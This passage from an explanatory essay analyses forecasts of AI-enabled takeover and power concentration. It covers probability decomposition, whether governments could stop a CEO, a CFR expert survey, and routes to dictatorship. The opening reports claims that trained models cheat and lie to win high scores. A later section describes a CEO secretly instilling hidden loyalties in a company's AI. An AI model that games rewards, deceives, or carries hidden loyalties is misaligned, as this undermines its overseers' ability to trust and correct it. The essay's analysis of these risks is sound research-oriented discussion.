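The 23% doesn't cover worlds in which AI systems obey no one. Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He says nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better,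 but still considers the risk exceptionally high with realistic policies.

The overall probability is the 23% multiplied by the chance that its assumptions hold. Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives this century, and a 50% chance that developers would then solve alignment. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.5 × 23%, or about 9%. If the chance of solving alignment were 90%, it would be about 17%.

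Both results leave out concentration of power that happens without superintelligence, or with AI that usually, but not always, obeys its owners. A ruler might manage with AI that sometimes fails, as rulers have managed with unreliable officials. The overall chance could therefore be higher than this multiplication gives.

### Why small disagreements produce large differences

Forecasters often break a route into steps, guess the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the guesses. Suppose one person thinks that:

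- there is a 40% chance that one company gets far ahead of its rivals;
- if so, there is a 50% chance that its head gains personal control of its AI;
- if so, there is a 25% chance that the government fails to stop him;
- if so, there is an 80% chance that nobody removes him later.

Multiplying these gives 4%. Two other people might differ from this person by only ten percentage points at each step.

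| Step | Lower guesses | Middle guesses | Higher guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company gets far ahead | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Its head gains personal control of its AI | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| The government fails to stop him | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Nobody removes him later | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| All four happen | 1.3% | 4% | 9.5% |

The highest result is more than seven times the lowest, though the three people seem to agree fairly closely on each step.

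A ten-point change in a guess affects the result most when the guess is small. Raising only the 25% to 35% increases the middle result from 4% to 5.6%, while raising only the 80% to 90% increases it to 4.5%. In this example, the result depends most on whether the government would fail to stop the company. The low figure for company leaders in *Paths to extreme power concentration* is based on the same judgement.

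Each guess must assume the earlier steps have already happened. For example, a government that could easily stop an ordinary company might struggle to stop one far ahead of every rival. If the government had a 50% chance of failing in that situation, the middle result would double to 8%.

The estimate can also depend on how finely a forecaster divides the problem. If a forecaster gives the last step an 80% chance, then splits it into two steps and gives each 80%, the estimate falls by a fifth even though the forecaster has learned nothing new. Adding routes raises the estimate, since ten separate routes at 2% each add up to about 20%.

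### Could a government stop a company leader?

A year before the 23% estimate, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) described how a chief executive might become the world's effective dictator, an outcome the AI Futures Project's team calls "all-too-plausible".

The argument also assumes that alignment is solved, and the main danger it describes is a chief executive who secretly makes the company's AI loyal to himself. A government can see a company's revenue, data centres and contracts, but not this loyalty, and it might even give the company more power by buying its systems. Kastner therefore wants several parties to oversee training, companies to publish how they intend their models to behave, and nobody to have unmonitored access to the most advanced systems.

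A government might also see the danger but depend too heavily on AI to act. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Developers already use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Auditors may need it to catch subtler fraud, and armies may eventually depend on it completely to defend against other countries' AI-run armies. A government that shut down its main AI supplier at that point would disarm itself.

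But Cotra also wrote in June 2026 that the top companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were within a few months of one another in capability. While the gap stays that small, a government can switch suppliers. A government can also act quickly, as the US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic that month showed.

The low figure of 8% for company leaders looks reasonable as long as the leading companies stay close together. If one of them pulled far ahead in AI research, its government would have fewer alternatives to that company and less ability to examine its systems, and 8% could be much too low. The estimate therefore depends on how much advances in AI speed up further AI research, which is uncertain.

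### Would it be safer to put governments in charge?

Heads of government may be the more likely dictators, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively concludes that a government, rather than a company, should lead the first project to build AGI if that project could grow into a world government. Company boards and shareholder votes were never meant to control political power, and nobody has tested whether they can. By default, a private company's AGI would follow either the chief executive or the company's own governance. Forethought thinks that following the chief executive would probably lead to autocracy in practice, and that under company governance the chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it.

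The two positions are compatible, because one concerns what is likely and the other what would be desirable. Policy can also change the probabilities, since they depend on how the forecaster expects the world to develop. If the United States took over its leading AI company, the risk from company leaders acting alone would fall, but a president would already control the project and would no longer need a willing partner.

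Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants neither a single company nor a single government to control AI. In a September 2026 CBS interview, quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he said that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could. He suggested some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, which he said would take years to build. He has an obvious interest in the question, since he would lose his company in a government takeover.

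*Obsolete* argues that a truly democratic process would first ask whether anyone should build this technology at all, and that Amodei and his competitors have already decided this for everyone else. It also objects that companies are free to ignore what the public tells them.

Joint oversight would make it harder for one president and one company to seize power, which is one of the two largest routes, because other governments would have to agree or look away. It would do much less about the other, an autocracy catching up, and lengthy negotiations might even help the autocracy.

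The three kinds of holder also gain power in different ways. Stead and Hobbs give the examples of a government that adds AI to its existing security forces, an aggressor that can suddenly overcome defenders, and a developer that sells AI to everyone but keeps nearly all the profit. Giving more people access to AI could help them resist the first two, but it would do little to stop the developer, which becomes dominant even though everyone already has access.

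### What foreign-policy experts expect by 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked a larger group of experts a narrower question. Its survey ran from 30 April to 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses. According to Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, respondents moved a slider on a scale from two or three actors to dozens to show how many they thought would be able to build frontier AI in 2035.

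On this question, 46% expected capability to stay concentrated and 54% expected it to spread. An average of all the answers would fall in the middle, but only 10% of respondents chose a score near there. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggest that respondents hold two incompatible views of the technology. Some expect better AI to keep requiring more data and computing power, which few can afford. Others expect a breakthrough that makes frontier models smaller and cheaper.

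Respondents agreed more about companies. Nearly 70% expected the leading AI companies to gain more political leverage from AI than any other nonstate actors, and 75% expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state. Only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping up with AI. Respondents' main domestic worries were job losses, democratic backsliding, and AI companies gaining control of the regulators meant to supervise them.

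This is consistent with an estimate that puts most of the risk on heads of government, because a company can gain a great deal of leverage without anyone in it coming close to controlling the future. It might win lower taxes, weaker rules and large contracts while the government stayed in charge. A company with that much influence would also be a natural partner for a president who wanted more power.

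The survey also asked which events would make AI capability more or less concentrated. More than 60% said it would become more concentrated if a government nationalised an AI company or a serious accident occurred. More than 65% said it would spread after a major open-source release or if poorer countries pooled their computing power. Surprisingly, 43% thought a binding international treaty would concentrate capability. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents were thinking of nuclear treaties, which limit how many countries have the weapons. A treaty meant to make AI safer could therefore leave fewer competitors to check one another.

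### How much weight the survey can bear

CFR emailed its survey to its own members and members of a network of foreign-policy institutes, so the results describe the people who chose to reply rather than experts in general. Of those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America, 41% were 65 or older and 1% were under 35. On a scale of one to five, 73% rated their knowledge of international relations at four or five, but 39% did so for technical developments in AI.

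Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected capability to stay concentrated, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or older. Without the oldest group, about 57% expected concentration, which reverses the overall result. We can't tell from this which group is right. Younger respondents may follow the technology more closely, while older ones have seen earlier technologies spread beyond the few countries that experts expected to keep them.

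Only 237 people answered every section, so some results are based on fewer answers than the headline number of respondents. The question about concentration is also only loosely related to extreme power, because three companies in different countries could keep one another in check for decades, and a world with dozens of frontier developers could still contain dozens of dictators.

### What the numbers can rank

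The routes behind the 23% differ mainly in who takes power, so matching them to the four channels takes some interpretation.

| Route | Estimate | Channels it would probably use |
|---|---|---|
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies | One of the two largest | Knowledge, through a research lead, then military force or economic growth |
| A democratic head of government teams up with an AI company | One of the two largest | Legitimacy of elected government, with help from the company's research lead and perhaps automated force |
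| A company leader acts without a government | About 8% for all such routes together | Knowledge, through a research lead or hidden loyalties, then money, persuasion or force |

A research lead matters in all three rows, and military force could too. The estimates therefore give a tentative ranking of who might take power, but they can't directly rank the channels. None of the routes requires wages to collapse, but automation could make each of them easier by replacing soldiers and officials who might refuse to help.

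To rank the channels, a forecaster would have to estimate how much the total risk would fall if each one became safer. Suppose three routes have chances of 8%, 7% and 5%, and no two can happen together, so the total is 20%. If all three need a research lead, halving the chance of such a lead cuts the total to 10%. If only the first two need automated weapons, halving the chance that those weapons obey an unlawful order cuts it to 12.5%. Research leads matter more in this example, but a government might find it much easier to make rules for its own weapons than to slow AI research, and that would also affect the best use of its effort.

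The estimates also can't show which danger is most urgent, because "this century" includes both 2030 and 2090. A route with a small chance in the next five years may need attention sooner than one with a larger chance in the next fifty. The people who publish such numbers mostly work on the problem or write about it, and they probably take it more seriously than people who never made an estimate. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero has little reason to calculate it.
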